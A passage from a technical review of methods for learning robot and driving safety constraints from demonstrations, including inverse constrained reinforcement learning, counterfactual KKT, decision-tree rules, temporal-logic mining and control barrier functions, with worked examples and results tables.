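| Push a box | 57.2 / −0.6 | 55.8 / −9.1 | 88.0 / 0.8 | 245.4 / 1.5 | 0 / 7.5 |

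SafeQIL had fewer violations than ICRL on all four tasks, under both ICRL settings tested. But it was still far from safe, whereas the human demonstrator never broke a rule and earned more reward on three of the tasks. SafeQIL's results on the button task also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation (73.0) larger than the mean.

More demonstrations generally made the methods worse. With eight times as many recordings of the goal task, SafeQIL's average violation score plus one standard deviation slightly exceeded that of the robot with no constraint. Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect the demonstrator's habits changed over several days of recording, leaving similar states paired with conflicting actions.

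A further drawback of SafeQIL for motion planning is that it produces a policy but no separate constraint, so an engineer cannot read a clearance from it or extract a rule for the planner to enforce. Its network φ measures familiarity, much like the density thresholds in the next section.

### Counterfactual KKT: imagined shortcuts

An *offline* method learns from stored recordings and never explores. Zhang and colleagues used one such method, ICSDICE, as their main baseline. ICSDICE takes safe demonstrations and a second set of recordings that may contain violations. It uses both to construct behaviour that earns more reward than the demonstrator, then uses that behaviour to locate unsafe regions. Collecting the second set on a real robot may still be dangerous.

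Zhang and colleagues' own method, Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), needs only the safe set to learn a constraint. It first trains a network on the demonstrations to predict the next state. It then takes 24-step segments of the demonstrations, randomly changes the actions, and predicts where each changed sequence would lead. It scores each sequence by its predicted reward plus an estimate of the reward still to come, so that rushing into a bad position does not raise the score. If a changed sequence scores higher than the original, CF-KKT treats it as unsafe.

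As with the earlier counterfactuals, this would be a proof if the predictions were exact and the demonstrations globally optimal. Neither condition holds exactly, especially since the network was trained only on safe motion and has to extrapolate elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked the selected sequences against the true rules in five simulated tasks. Between 92% and 100% of the sequences contained at least one unsafe state. For the runner with a position limit, none were unsafe after one step, but 83% were unsafe at the last step, because position takes time to respond to a change in the motors.

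The constraint network learns from these sequences and from the KKT conditions at the demonstrated states. Zhang and colleagues apply the conditions to each step separately, because the equations for whole trajectories made training unstable. This omits the links between time steps that the full KKT conditions contain.

When the form of the rule is known, the learned dynamics can instead go directly into a mixed-integer KKT problem. Zhang and colleagues tried this with one demonstration per robot. The first two rows give a clearance, the radius of a forbidden sphere, and the other two give the rearmost permitted position.

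| Robot | True value | KKT with learned dynamics | ICSDICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 0.20 | 0.22 | – |
| Quadcopter | 8 | 8 | – |
| Two-legged runner | −3 | −2.98 | −1.23 |
| Ant | −3 | −2.05 | −3.99 |

For the ant, the KKT estimate excludes about one unit of safe space, while the ICSDICE estimate would let the robot go almost one unit too far back.

The harder tests did not specify the form of the rule. CF-KKT's constraint network used 50,000 recorded steps of safe behaviour, and ICSDICE also had 200,000 steps that could include violations. The table gives violations per 1,000 steps, followed by the share of states in the larger set that the true rule and CF-KKT's learned rule permit.

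| Robot and forbidden states | CF-KKT violations | ICSDICE violations | Permitted by true rule | Permitted by CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed above 0.5 | 2.8 | 87.5 | 77% | 68% |
| Ant, total joint speed above 1 | 15.3 | 82.3 | 63% | 53% |
| Hopper, foot angle above 0.3 | 17.6 | 110.6 | 45% | 24% |
| Runner, position behind −3 | 54.3 | 83.0 | 51% | 36% |
| Walker, forward speed above 1 | 74.3 | 170.1 | 26% | 20% |

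CF-KKT had fewer violations than ICSDICE on all five tasks and more reward on two. Its rule permitted fewer states than the true rule on all five tasks, yet the robots still broke the true rule, so a learned rule can be too strict overall and still too loose where the robot goes.

The result also depends partly on data that might contain violations. CF-KKT learned its constraint from safe data alone, but to turn each learned constraint into a policy for the robots in the table, Zhang and colleagues trained on the larger set after removing the steps that the constraint marked as unsafe.

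With only the imagined shortcuts, the network ranked unsafe states above safe ones fairly well but set its threshold so low that it rejected every state in the larger set. With only the KKT conditions, it was too permissive on four of the five tasks and ranked states little better than chance on four.

### Requirements and guarantees

The methods differ most in where their evidence about unsafe states comes from.

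| Method | Reward | Dynamics | Source of unsafe behaviour | What the theory guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | Known | Known transition probabilities | Calculated paths | Step-by-step selection removes at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size |
| ICRL with a network | Known | Simulator | Trial and error | No guarantee of finding the true constraint |
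| Multi-task game | Known for each task | Simulator | Trial and error | Nearly the demonstrator's safety and reward on average, given enough rounds and tasks |
| SafeQIL | Observed | Simulator or robot | Trial and error | A bound on Q-values that holds only for yes-or-no safety labels |
| ICSDICE | Recorded | Stored recordings | Recordings that may contain violations | Little about the accuracy of the constraint |
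| CF-KKT | Known, with derivatives | Learned from safe recordings | Imagined shortcuts | Selected shortcuts are unsafe if the predictions are exact and the demonstrations globally optimal |

None of these guarantees ensures a conservative estimate of the safe set. The KKT method does ensure one when it has exact dynamics, the right form of rule and locally optimal demonstrations. An engineer who knows that the rule is a clearance should therefore keep that form and learn only the dynamics, as in the swimmer and quadcopter tests. Each used one demonstration, so the two tests provide little evidence of how often the approach would fail.

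The usual test tasks are also easier than a real table. Of the 18 methods in Liu and colleagues' survey, 12 assume that the demonstrations cover the whole environment. Most of the tests above used computer-generated demonstrations and a fixed limit on one quantity. Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded their own demonstrations because they knew of no public human ones for their set of tasks. Liu and colleagues open with a harder example than any of these tests, in which cars merge on a motorway and the safe gap shrinks in slow, dense traffic and grows in bad weather.

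## Reading rules off a learned model of behaviour

The methods so far compare a demonstration with something better that the demonstrator could have done. A simpler approach uses only what demonstrators usually do. A computer fits a *behaviour model*, which predicts or scores what a demonstrator would do, and an engineer then turns the model into a rule. The engineer can forbid everything that scores below a threshold, or extract conditions that people can read, such as "stay at least 0.30 m from the vase". In its basic form, this approach needs no cost function, dynamics or simulator. That suits traffic, where cameras have recorded many thousands of drivers whose goals nobody knows.

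### Choosing a percentile

Suppose a person carries the cup past the vase many times, and the closest approaches follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.44 m and a standard deviation of 0.06 m. The 1st percentile is the distance that 1% of the passes fall below:

1st percentile: 0.44 − 2.33 × 0.06 ≈ 0.30 m

5th percentile: 0.44 − 1.64 × 0.06 ≈ 0.34 m

Either number could serve as the clearance, and nothing in the recordings favours one over the other. The choice only determines whether one in 100 or one in 20 of the person's own passes counts as a violation. But a single bad camera reading hardly changes a percentile, whereas it can determine the whole clearance in the relaxed KKT method.

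Percentiles also depend on which tasks the engineer records. Suppose half the recordings come from a table where the vase stands out of the way and the cup never comes within 0.70 m of it. The 1st percentile of all the recordings is then the 2nd percentile of the close passes, so the clearance rises to about 0.32 m. The 5th percentile rises to about 0.36 m, even though the person's behaviour near the vase hasn't changed.

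Drivers' behaviour also depends on the setting. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (2018) fitted distributions to *time headway*, the time a driver takes to reach the point where the car in front is now. The average was 1.42 seconds on highways and 2.07 seconds on local roads, so a threshold from one kind of road would not fit the other.

### Rules from a decision tree

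*Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) finds many thresholds at once. A *one-class* model learns only from examples of acceptable behaviour. Each recorded moment becomes a list of features, such as speeds and distances. The algorithm estimates how densely the recordings fill each feature's range and cuts the range into intervals around the peaks in density. It then splits the data on the feature that gives the cleanest division and repeats the procedure inside each interval. This produces a set of boxes around the recorded behaviour, and anything outside them counts as a violation.

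In the paper's example, an agent travels from (0.1, 0.1) to (0.9, 0.9) round a forbidden rectangle, and the tree produces two boxes:

0.1 ≤ x ≤ 0.7 and 0.1 ≤ y ≤ 0.3

0.7 ≤ x ≤ 0.9 and 0.1 ≤ y ≤ 0.9

The space outside these boxes gives six rules about what is forbidden. Some of them, such as "x is below 0.1", only mark where the recordings stop.

To remove such rules, Baert and colleagues use the learned rules to train a new policy in a simulator. The policy receives a violation score of 1 whenever it breaks a rule, and the training algorithm adjusts how heavily these violations count. The software records how often it checks each rule and how often the policy breaks it. In the published examples, it drops every rule that the policy breaks in fewer than 0.1% of checks. This is counterfactual inference again, because a policy trained to maximise reward will break a rule only where doing so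 increases its reward. The only rule left in the example forbids y above 0.3 while x is between 0.1 and 0.7.

The paper's theoretical argument has a gap. It relies on the safe set being *convex*, meaning that the straight line between any two safe points is also safe, and the paper states that joining boxes preserves convexity. But (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8) each lie in one of the two boxes, while their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), lies in neither. The rules may still work in practice, but the convexity argument does not guarantee it.

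Baert and colleagues tested the method on a simulated point-shaped robot and a simulated car, which had to reach a goal or push a box to it without entering hazards. The demonstrations came from a policy trained with the true constraints. Policies trained with the learned rules came close to the demonstrating policy's reward and violation score. An inverse constrained reinforcement learning method failed to find a satisfactory policy from the same kind of demonstrations.

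The rules carried over to another robot better than to another task. These are the results for the point robot on the goal task:

| Source of the rules | Reward | Violation score |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reaching a goal | 13.9 | 27.9 |
| Car, reaching a goal | 12.2 | 41.0 |
| Point robot, pushing a box | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Car, pushing a box | 0.1 | 13.9 |

Box-pushing demonstrations produced stricter rules, which reduced violations on the goal task but left the robot almost unable to do it. Rules learned from the goal task raised the point robot's violation score on the pushing task from 26.2 to 54.5.

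The team also learned rules from human drivers in highD, a dataset of drone recordings of German motorways. Kruber, Wurst and colleagues (2019), in *Highway traffic data*, count around 110,500 vehicles in it. In a simulator built from these recordings, the policy with learned rules had fewer collisions and left the road less often than a policy with a hand-designed reward. The rules that survived pruning include:

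- a forward speed between 20.67 and 47.47 m/s
- at least 18.83 m to the vehicles ahead and behind in the same lane
- at least 2.02 m to the right edge of the road

### Learned constraints inside a driving planner

A few thresholds cannot easily describe a whole traffic scene. In *How To Not Drive*, Rezaee and Yadmellat (2021) instead draw each scene as a small overhead image covering 16 by 64 m. They train a *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The network reconstructs unfamiliar scenes much less accurately than familiar ones, so the size of the error indicates how unusual a scene is. For example, when the researchers placed their car too close to another vehicle, that vehicle was missing from the reconstruction.

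Rezaee and Yadmellat use a planner to help select which unusual steps to forbid. For each recorded situation, the planner generates 91 candidate paths from 7 sideways positions and 13 speeds, discards those that the current constraint forbids, and picks the best of the rest. A second network then learns to treat the human driver's steps as permitted and the planner's unusual steps as forbidden. The planner picks new paths under the updated constraint, and the cycle repeats.

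The team tested the result on NGSIM, a set of overhead recordings of American traffic. The planner collided in 0.5% of cases, left the road in 0.3%, and found no permitted path in 1.6%. Rezaee and Yadmellat attribute these last failures to a constraint that was too restrictive. One collision in 200 plans would be far too many for a car that replans throughout a journey, and the test was easier than real driving because the planner made only one plan per situation and the other cars followed their recorded paths whatever it did.

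Saeidi Mobarakeh, Khamidehi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Soft Driving Constraints from Vectorized Scene Embeddings while Imitating Expert Trajectories*, describe the scene with *vectors*, short line segments that trace lanes and the paths of vehicles. One network gives each candidate trajectory τ a reward r(τ) for resembling human driving. Another gives it a constraint value c(τ) between 0 (violation) and 1 (acceptable). The planner selects a trajectory with probability

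P(τ) = c(τ)·exp(r(τ)) / (sum of c·exp(r) over all candidates)

Suppose two candidate trajectories have rewards of 2 and 1. Without constraint values, the planner gives the higher-reward trajectory a probability of 73%. If that trajectory has a constraint value of 0.1 and the other has 0.9, its probability falls to 23%. The constraint is *soft* because a large enough reward can still outweigh it. Here, the riskier trajectory becomes the more probable one again once its reward exceeds the other's by more than 2.2.

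Engineers define violations for this system with three checks, rather than deriving them from the human recordings. The checks cover collisions, leaving the map, and standing still when a safe way forward exists. Trajectories that fail a check get the label 0, the one closest to the human driver's gets 1, and the rest get no label. The method therefore learns to predict known kinds of failure and does not discover an unknown clearance.

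With all three checks, the share of simulated drives that ended in a collision was 24.6% on inD, a drone dataset of German intersections, compared with 29.6% for the same planner without constraints. On TrafficJams, which covers congested highways, it fell from 36.9% to 27.1%. Off-road driving fell to zero on both. These are clear improvements, but about a quarter of the drives still ended in a collision.

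### DRIVE

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIVE*, score the change from one moment to the next. Their behaviour model gives each change, or *transition*, the likelihood

p(next state | current state) ∝ exp(−φ)

Here φ is a learned non-negative function that is small for human-like transitions. The rule permits a transition if φ ≤ 0.05, or equivalently if exp(−φ) is at least 0.951.

Geng and colleagues fit φ by maximum likelihood, but they treat the normalising term as a constant in their formula. Taken literally, the formula gives a best fit of φ = 0 everywhere, so the rule would permit every transition. The software may work differently, since the appendix describes a neural network that predicts transition likelihoods.

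A *convex planner* then searches for the best trajectory. In a convex problem, every local optimum is a global one, so solvers are fast and reliable. Keeping a distance from another car is not a convex condition, because the permitted space surrounds a forbidden disc. For inD and rounD, a dataset of roundabouts, the planner therefore first solves the problem without the distance rule. It then draws a straight boundary between the two cars, solves again, and repeats this for three rounds in total.

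Geng and colleagues set the distance at 10 m, alongside fixed limits on speed and acceleration, and did not learn it from the recordings. Some human drivers came closer than that. In one published case, a recorded car stays within 10 m of the car in front for an extended time, and the planner finds no solution. When minimising travel time, the planner failed in 6.4% of inD cases, 19.2% of rounD cases and 15.8% of highD cases, mostly where the 10 m limit conflicted with the cars' starting positions or routes. The learned rule cannot have caused these failures, because the planning algorithms in the appendix do not include it.

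The main claim for DRIVE is a soft-violation rate of 0%. A soft violation is a transition with φ above 0.05, so this rate shows only that the planned trajectories satisfy DRIVE's own learned rule. All three competing methods also scored 0% on the first inD recording. The next table gives the results for the convex planner.

| Test | Success rate | Collision violations | Soft violations |
|---|---|---|---|
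| inD, first recording | 85.5% | 1.2% | 0.00% |
| inD, second recording | 85.1% | 3.3% | 0.08% |
| rounD | 84.7% | 4.7% | 0.00% |
| highD | 84.5% | 4.6% | 0.00% |

On rounD and highD, the planner broke the collision rule in more than 4% of cases with no soft violations, so the learned rule is a poor indicator of collisions. Geng and colleagues' table shows that two competing methods reached success rates of 87.8% and 89.2% on the same recording where DRIVE reached 86%, although they describe DRIVE's rate as the best in the comparison.

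### Rare behaviour and unsafe behaviour

The main objection to reading rules off behaviour is that such rules can forbid safe actions because they are rare and allow dangerous ones because they are common. The rules learned from highD do both. Their minimum speed is about 74 km/h, so a driver who slows down for a traffic jam breaks them. Their minimum distance of 18.83 m puts a following car about 0.9 seconds behind the car ahead at the lowest permitted speed, but only 0.4 seconds behind at the highest.

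Emergency braking is another rare action that a planner needs. Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations*, looked for acceleration or braking above 6 m/s² in four datasets. In one of them, DeepUrban, the share of road users exceeding this threshold rounds to zero. A density model trained on DeepUrban might therefore rule out hard braking needed to prevent a crash.

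Following too closely, by contrast, is common. *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning* (2019) fitted a lognormal distribution to headways in 1,341 car-following events from NGSIM. Germany recommends a headway of 1.8 seconds and fines drivers below 0.9 seconds, and about 11% of the fitted distribution lies below that limit. The 5th percentile is about 0.74 seconds and the 1st is about 0.55 seconds, so a minimum headway set at either percentile would permit driving that is fined in Germany.

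American drivers also often ignore the three-second gap their country recommends. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues, 2022) found that only a little over half of the drivers in a large Waymo dataset kept to it strictly, and even that share includes drivers with nobody in front of them.

One response is to label behaviour "forbidden" only if the demonstrator had a reason to choose it. *How To Not Drive* applies this label only to the paths its planner prefers. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* is more cautious. It treats the states on a higher-reward path as a mixture of safe and unsafe, and trains a classifier to separate them.

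These counterfactual labels require a known reward, which *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) also assumes. If nobody ever carries the cup through an empty corner of the table, a density threshold forbids the corner. A method given the person's preference for short paths does not forbid it, because that preference already explains why nobody took the longer path through the corner.

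*Learning constraints over beliefs in autonomous vehicle operations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Witwicki, 2024) describes a method that Nissan North America patented in August 2025 (US patent 12,391,274). Because its sensors are imperfect, the vehicle keeps a *belief*, a probability for each state it might be in. The method learns constraints from user demonstrations by sampling possible constraints and labelling counterfactual sequences of beliefs. The vehicle then takes a permitted action whose probability exceeds a threshold. The patent is not evidence that the method works well or that any car uses it.

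Counterfactual labels and known rewards help with safe actions that are rare, but not with dangerous ones that are common. If most drivers follow too closely, close following will count as safe in the recordings. *DexDICE* (2026) limits how often a policy can enter unsafe regions, but its guarantee assumes that every action in its safe demonstrations really was safe. Kurenkov and colleagues recommend filtering out bad driving before training, but a filter needs thresholds, such as the 1.5 m from cyclists that they take from German law. An engineer who filters by that distance is setting the clearance in advance instead of learning it from the recordings.

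Human review can catch both kinds of error if people can understand the rules. Baert and colleagues question one of their highD rules, which pushes a car out of the right-hand lane when the lane to its left is clear for more than 300 m in both directions. This conflicts with German law, which generally requires drivers to keep as far to the right as possible, with exceptions such as dense traffic (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020, *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*). A reviewer can spot this mistake because the rule is about lanes and distances. Some of the rules for the simulated point robot would be much harder to judge because they combine seven inequalities on the readings of four distance sensors.

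## Learning rules that depend on time and order

Most of the rules so far apply to each moment separately, but some depend on what happened earlier. The instruction "keep the cup upright and 0.30 m from the vase until it is over the tray" lapses once the cup reaches the tray, even if the cup later moves away, so a planner has to keep track of whether the cup has been there. KCL, the video method, could assign different rules to different stages of a task, but its designers had to supply the possible sequences of stages.

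*Temporal logic* expresses such rules with yes-or-no conditions and a few operators:

- "Always A", written G A, requires A to hold at every moment.
- "Eventually A", written F A, requires A to hold at least once.
- "A until B", written A U B, requires B to hold at some moment and A to hold at every moment before it.

*Signal temporal logic* (STL) builds its conditions from measured quantities and adds time limits, so F[0,8] means "within 8 seconds". *Parametric* STL leaves some of the numbers open. With ∧ for "and", the rule for the cup becomes:

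(tilt ≤ a ∧ distance ≥ d) U[0,τ] (over the tray)

The parameters θ are now the tilt limit a, the clearance d and the deadline τ. *Survey on mining signal temporal logic specifications* (Bartocci, Mateis and colleagues, 2022) describes a shortcut for finding the values that fit a recording. A smaller d or a longer τ only makes this formula easier to satisfy, so one check covers a range of values. If d = 0.25 m and τ = 6 s fit, for example, every smaller clearance and longer deadline fits too.

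### Scoring a recording

Suppose a recording has one distance reading per second, and the cup reaches the tray, which stands beside the vase, at 4 seconds.

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to vase (m) | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Distance − 0.25 (m) | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.09 | −0.07 |

The *robustness* ρ of a formula measures how comfortably a recording satisfies it. For "always, distance ≥ d", it is the smallest margin:

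ρ = minimum over t of (distance(t) − d)

With d = 0.25 m, the score is −0.07, so the recording breaks the rule by 7 cm. For "distance ≥ 0.25 until over the tray", only the first four readings count, and their smallest margin is 0.05. If the cup ends up 0.10 m inside the tray's edge, the tray condition scores 0.10, and the whole formula scores the smaller of the two, 0.05. An error of less than 5 cm in every margin could not change the verdict. If the formula also limits tilt, the minimum compares degrees with metres, so an engineer has to rescale one of them.

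The choice of operator also affects the clearance d. The largest value that fits this recording is 0.18 m with "always" and 0.30 m with "until".

Robustness is also useful when people write the formulas themselves. *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2021) uses it to rank demonstrations against formulas that the user provides, and then to train a robot. Learning the formula from the demonstrations is harder.

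### Why the best score gives a useless threshold

If all the recordings obey the rule, choosing the d with the highest robustness gives a clearance of zero, because lowering d always raises the robustness. *TeLEx*, by Jha, Tiwari and colleagues, gives the example of a signal x that always stays above 0. The formula "always x > −100" has higher robustness than "always x > 0", although it is nearly worthless.

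TeLEx therefore looks for a *tight* formula, one that the recordings satisfy but would break after a small change to its numbers. It replaces each margin r with

P(r) = 1/(r + e^(−βr)) − e^(−r)

This function is negative when a reading breaks the rule and zero at the limit. It rises to a peak just inside the limit and then falls again. The constant β sets how sharp the peak is. For "always", TeLEx takes the lowest P among the readings. These are the scores for the four readings before the tray, with β = 20 and without a constant factor that depends on the time interval:

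| Clearance d (m) | Robustness | Tightness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | −0.01 | −0.18 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.22 | 0.08 | 2.57 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.72 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 1.33 |

Tightness peaks at about 0.22 m, so the learned clearance is 8 cm smaller than the closest pass. Raising β from 20 to 1,000 gives a clearance of about 0.298 m. If the engineer instead enters the distances in centimetres and leaves β at 20, the clearance is almost exactly 30 cm, so the choice of units affects the result. A larger β gives tighter thresholds, but Jha and colleagues note that it makes the optimisation less stable.

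Because P is smooth, a solver can use its gradient. This made TeLEx 30 to 100 times faster than a gradient-free search, which failed to finish within an hour for formulas with more than 18 unknown parameters.

When a formula has several unknown numbers, many combinations can be tight. If both d and τ are unknown in "distance ≥ d throughout the first τ seconds", then 0.38 m for 1 second, 0.30 m for 3 seconds and 0.18 m for 4 seconds all fit the recording tightly. A second constant in TeLEx sets how much weight it gives to longer intervals, but the recording alone doesn't determine which combination to choose.

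A tight threshold also matches the recorded behaviour whether or not anyone intended that limit. In one test, two simulated agents patrolled a 10×10 grid, each heading for the nearest intruder. TeLEx learned a minimum separation of 4.998 units, although nobody had programmed one. The earlier recording at 0.45 m would likewise give a tight clearance threshold of about 0.45 m, although the person made no detour.

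### Adding the demonstrator's reasons

*Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) uses the demonstrator's efficiency to separate rules from coincidences. In a small test, a demonstrator left the straight path to visit a box whose edges were partly unknown. TeLEx, which was given the form of the rule, returned different tight boxes on different runs. The paper's method, which uses the KKT conditions, recovered the correct box.

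The method has to learn both the regions that a formula mentions and the way the formula combines them. The KKT conditions help with the regions, because they describe the motion once the demonstrator has decided what to visit and in what order. They don't explain that decision. The method therefore adds a search over formulas:

1. A solver proposes a formula with N parts, along with the parameters of its regions. Every demonstration must satisfy the formula, and the motion must satisfy the KKT conditions.
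2. A planner looks for a trajectory that satisfies the proposed formula at a cost below c/(1 + δ), where c is the demonstration's cost and δ is the allowance for inefficiency.
3. If the planner finds one, the formula is too weak. The trajectory becomes a counterexample that later formulas must reject.
4. If no formula with N parts is left, N increases by one.

In the original vase example with δ = 0.05, the planner rejects "eventually reach the goal" because the formula permits the straight path, whose cost is below the threshold. Adding a clearance of 0.30 m to the formula excludes every path with a cost below the threshold, so the planner no longer rejects it.

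However, the allowance can hide a rule. For human demonstrations with a robot arm, the team set δ to 0.7. At that value, the threshold in the vase example would be about 1.28, which no path can reach, so "eventually reach the goal" would pass the test. Another condition, *spec-optimality*, could still catch the mistake. If staying out of a region made the demonstrator's path score worse on the planning objective, the formula must include a requirement that explains staying out.

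The arm in that test had to press a tap's button, grasp a cup and take it to a customer, keeping the cup within tilt limits after grasping it. A person gave two demonstrations in virtual reality, and the team supplied approximate positions for the regions. The solver proposed three formulas, taking about 30 minutes for each:

- The first applied the tilt limits only after the cup reached the customer, and let the arm visit the button and cup in either order.
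- The second applied the tilt limits from the grasp onwards, but still allowed either order.
- The third also required the button before the cup, and was correct.

The counterexamples drove these corrections. The planner had saved effort by tilting the cup on the way and by visiting the cup first.

Chou and colleagues prove that the search returns the shortest formula that explains the demonstrations. The proof requires a planner that always finds a lower-cost trajectory if one exists, which their planner for complicated robots cannot guarantee. Their proof that the learned regions are conservative estimates covers only the case where the formula's structure and the cost function are already known.

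### Inverse Logic-Constraint Learning

*Inverse Logic-Constraint Learning* (ILCL; Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) removes the need for equations of motion. It adapts Kim and colleagues' game between a constraint and a policy, but uses a temporal formula as the constraint.

A *genetic algorithm* searches for the formula. It starts with formulas that apply one temporal operator to one or two comparisons, such as "always x < θ". It then swaps parts between formulas, replaces or deletes parts, and inserts new operators. A numerical search chooses the thresholds for each formula structure. A formula's score is the share of trajectories from earlier policies that break it, or zero if any demonstration breaks it. Larger formulas receive a penalty.

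A state with κ measurements gives 6κ + 8κ² simple formulas before the algorithm combines any of them. That is 860 formulas for the 10 measurements in the navigation tasks and 4,004 for the 22 in a peg-insertion task, so Cho and colleagues start from only some of the measurements.

Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to gain reward while satisfying the best formula. The software adds a memory to the robot's state to record, for example, whether the cup has already reached the tray. At the end of each run, it calculates a penalty for violations and spreads it evenly over the steps. The software adjusts the penalty's weight during training. The new policy's trajectories go back to the genetic algorithm, and the cycle repeats.

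ILCL learned from 20 demonstrations for each navigation task and 100 for each of the others. To check the formulas separately from the training, the team measured how often runs that obeyed an example of a learned formula broke the true rule.

| Task | True rule | Runs that broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | Always avoid red, and avoid blue until reaching green | 1.3% |
| Navigation 2 | Visit red, green and blue in that order | 18.5% |
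| Wiping | Press firmly between two points and avoid contact elsewhere | 0% |
| Peg insertion | Keep the peg touching the hole once it is tilted, and touching the gripper until it is in | 11.2% |

In the first navigation task, the learned clearances were 0.205 from red and 0.267 from blue. The true values were 0.20 and 0.25, so both errors made the learned rule more cautious.

ILCL's full policies did worse, breaking the true peg rule in 63.3% of runs in new environments with steeper holes. Most of these violations were small, and Cho and colleagues attribute them partly to ILCL's use of a soft penalty. The comparison also included three methods that learn constraints on single states, among them ICRL and Kim and colleagues' method, and two that imitate behaviour in stages. In new environments, all five broke the rules in more than 85.9% of runs, except that one imitation method broke them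 less often on the wiping task, where it often got stuck at the start.

A physical arm also inserted pegs into holes at three new angles, after four more hours of training on the real robot for each angle. For a fragile vase, an engineer would do better to give the learned formula to a planner as a hard constraint.

### Too many formulas

The search takes a lot of computation as formulas grow. *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties* (Bordais, Neider and Roy, 2024) proves that learning a formula is NP-complete when it may contain any number of operators that join two formulas, such as "and" or "until". No known algorithm solves every such problem in time that grows polynomially with its size.

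Even when the search succeeds, several formulas may fit the demonstrations. In another of Chou and colleagues' tests, a robot had to visit a mug, a coffee machine and a goal in that order. One demonstration did not reveal that the coffee machine came before the goal, because the best path was the same without that requirement. In a second room, the robot had to double back to keep the order, and this less efficient path revealed the rule. In a test with a quadrotor inspecting a building, a single demonstration produced a formula that mixed up the building and one of the places to visit. A second demonstration corrected the formula.

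A person can also settle such questions directly. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes software that keeps every formula up to a given size that fits the examples so far. It picks two of these formulas, constructs a sequence of events that one permits and the other forbids, and asks a person whether the sequence is acceptable. In the cup example, the cup could reach the tray and then pass close to the vase. Only the "until" formula permits this, so the person's answer eliminates either that formula or the "always" formula.

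With up to 5.1 million candidates, the method needed an average of 6.2 questions beyond ten initial examples. A computer classified the examples in place of a person and made no mistakes. The method works with yes-or-no events such as "close to the vase", so someone has to decide what distance counts as close.

A vision-language model can also shorten the search by proposing the formula's structure. In *Video2STL* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026), the model takes a video and writes formulas with blanks for the numbers. Successful robot trajectories then supply the thresholds and deadlines, and a separate set of successful trajectories filters out formulas that don't fit. The system uses the result as a reward, not as a limit. Its vocabulary for handling objects includes "near" but has no condition for keeping a minimum distance, so a designer would have to add one for the vase.

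All these methods assume that the recordings are accurate. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) allows for sensor errors by considering every version of a recording that differs from it in at most k yes-or-no readings. The learned formula must fit at least one version of each recording, except for a permitted share of recordings. The number of versions grows quickly with k. A recording with three conditions and ten time steps has 31 versions for k = 1 and 466 for k = 2.

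The formulas were usually closer to the true rules than those from a method that treats every reading as correct, but they were often still wrong. In a test with an air-conditioning system, the true rule was that if a room is hot and occupied, the cooling must come on at the next step. In three of four cases, the learned formula instead required the room to be occupied whenever the cooling is on, which reverses the rule and leaves out the temperature. In another test, a condition was never allowed to hold, but the learned formula ruled it out only at the first step. The same mistake with the vase would give a rule that protects it only at the start of the movement.

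## From a distance rule to a region the robot can stay in

A planner cannot protect the vase just by checking that the cup is at least 0.30 m away, because a moving arm needs room to stop. An arm that approaches at speed v and brakes at a rate a travels v²/(2a) before it stops. At 1 m/s, braking at 2 m/s², it travels 0.25 m, so it must start braking at least 0.55 m from the vase. An arm that is still moving at 1 m/s when it is 0.40 m away obeys the rule at that moment, but even with full braking it will cross the 0.30 m limit at about 0.77 m/s and stop only 0.15 m from the vase.

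| Approach speed (m/s) | Stopping distance (m) | Latest point to start braking (m from the vase) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

The *backward reachable tube* contains the unsafe set and all the states from which the robot can no longer avoid entering it. If s is the distance to the vase and v the approach speed, the tube for this arm is the set of states where s − v²/4 < 0.30. The formula assumes that the arm heads straight for the vase and can only brake. The tube is smaller if the arm can also swerve, and larger if there are disturbances such as a slippery load.

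*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is* the standard way to compute a tube. It assigns each state a value V, the smallest margin to the rule that the robot will reach if it uses its best commands against the worst possible disturbance. The tube is the set of states where V is negative. The solver stores V on a grid, which limits the method to systems with few dimensions. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* uses 200 values for each of a simulated car's three state variables, or 8 million grid points. Six variables at the same resolution would need 64 trillion points.

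### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* h(x) describes a region without a grid. It is positive inside the region, zero at the edge and negative outside. It is valid if, at every state in the region and just around it, the robot has some command that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, often a constant k times h. The condition lets h fall quickly deep inside the region, only slowly near the edge, and not at all at the edge. A robot that starts inside and always uses commands that satisfy this condition never leaves. A region with this property is *forward invariant*.

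The distance to the limit, h = s − 0.30, is not a valid barrier function for the braking arm. If the arm reaches the limit at 1 m/s, h is falling at 1 m/s, and no command can change the speed instantly. Subtracting the stopping distance as well gives a valid function, h = s − 0.30 − v²/4. When the arm brakes at a rate b,

dh/dt = −v + vb/2

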